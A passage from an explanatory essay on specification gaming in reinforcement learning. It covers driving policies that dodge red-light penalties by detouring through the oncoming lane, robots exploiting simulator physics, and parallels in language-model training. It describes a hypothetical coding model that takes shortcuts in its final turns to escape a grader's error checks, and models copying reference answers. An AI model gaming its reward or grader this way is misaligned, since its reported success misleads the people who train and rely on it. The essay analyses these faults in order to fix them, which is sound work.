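Jaeger and colleagues describe this exploit as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower its return but a very different policy could do better. Many of their training runs eventually escaped it. The late risks, by contrast, are the best possible solution in the twenty-step model, so more training can't be expected to remove them.

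The self-play study from Tartu gives a more dangerous example. Sisask and colleagues modelled each traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised cars for crossing the line while it was red. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so a car could drive around it on the wrong side of the road and enter the junction without a penalty.

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by their Transformer policy and estimate that about 16 per cent (roughly 18) were of this kind. In the other 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The CARLA test counted that as a violation if the car was not yet fully inside the junction, but the training rules did not.

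The detour does not depend on the end of an episode, because this training counts reward beyond the time limit. A higher penalty for crossing the line would only make the detour more attractive. It would be better to penalise entering the junction on red from any lane. A policy may not exploit the loophole, however. Sisask and colleagues note that Gigaflow had very few red-light violations, although as far as they know it modelled traffic lights in much the same way.

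### Whether it is only a software bug

When a goal distance leaks by accident, the input fault can fairly be called an ordinary software bug. Someone put a number in the wrong list, and the repair is to take it out. The same is true of code that mistakenly records a time limit as a termination, where correcting the code makes the program do what its designer intended.

Ending the episode at the goal is different, because the code does what the designer asked. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a similar objection about simulated robots that exploit errors in a physics engine. One robot was supposed to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction", in this case a false assumption about the simulator's physics. The car's designer has falsely assumed that nothing important happens after arrival, and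 debugging will not reveal this mistake if the program runs as intended.

The classification also affects how an engineer fixes the leak. An engineer who treats it as a bug will remove only the goal distance, even if the policy still has a step counter. Treating it as specification gaming leads the engineer to also correct the boundary between the policy's inputs and those reserved for the value estimate.

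The classification also changes how a team should judge the repair. Engineers usually expect a bug fix to maintain or improve a system's score, so they may undo this one when the training score falls.

Knox and colleagues object to the term "specification gaming" because, they argue, it unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed objective. This matters during a repair because an engineer who thinks of the policy as a cheat may try a larger network or a different training algorithm when the fault is in the task.

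### The parallel in language-model training

Developers of language models also choose what information to give the critic. *SWEET-RL* (2025) trains models on multi-turn programming and design tasks, using a critic that receives training-time information hidden from the model. Its success and win rates were 6 percentage points higher than those of other leading algorithms.

*Le Critique* reports its largest gain on Sudoku, where the model fills in one cell per turn and the critic has the solved grid. Without the grid, the critic must determine whether a half-finished puzzle still has a solution, which amounts to solving much of it. The grid therefore helps much as the goal distance helps a driving critic. The condition for avoiding bias is also the same. The critic may use a reference answer fixed in advance, but not the grader's feedback on the response it is helping to judge.

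The parallel is weaker if the reference answer reaches the model itself. A policy can use a goal distance to predict when costs will stop counting, whereas a model can use a reference answer to earn the reward in every response. Krakovna and colleagues give a student copying someone else's homework as an everyday example of specification gaming, and a model that copies the reference answer is doing the same thing. Its accuracy will fall when users ask it questions without supplying the answers, as happens after a supervised data leak. Testing the model without the answer would expose the copying, but counting later costs would not, because the copied answer is correct.

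Hidden information can also influence a model through a teacher. In the self-distillation methods that *Le Critique* discusses, a copy of the model receives extra information, such as feedback on a finished response, and the model learns to match the copy's output without that information. This changes which policy is best, and the copy may favour reasoning that the model can't reproduce from its own input, a problem similar to the one the privileged driving teacher creates. *Le Critique* treats this problem mainly as a source of unstable training that developers have to control.

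A coding model would match the car more closely if it worked for a fixed number of turns and could see how many were left. Suppose a shortcut saves effort now but causes an error two turns later, and the grader deducts points for errors only during the session. The model could then write careful code until the last two turns and take shortcuts in those. The grader could remove that incentive by continuing to test the code after the session ends and deducting points for any errors.
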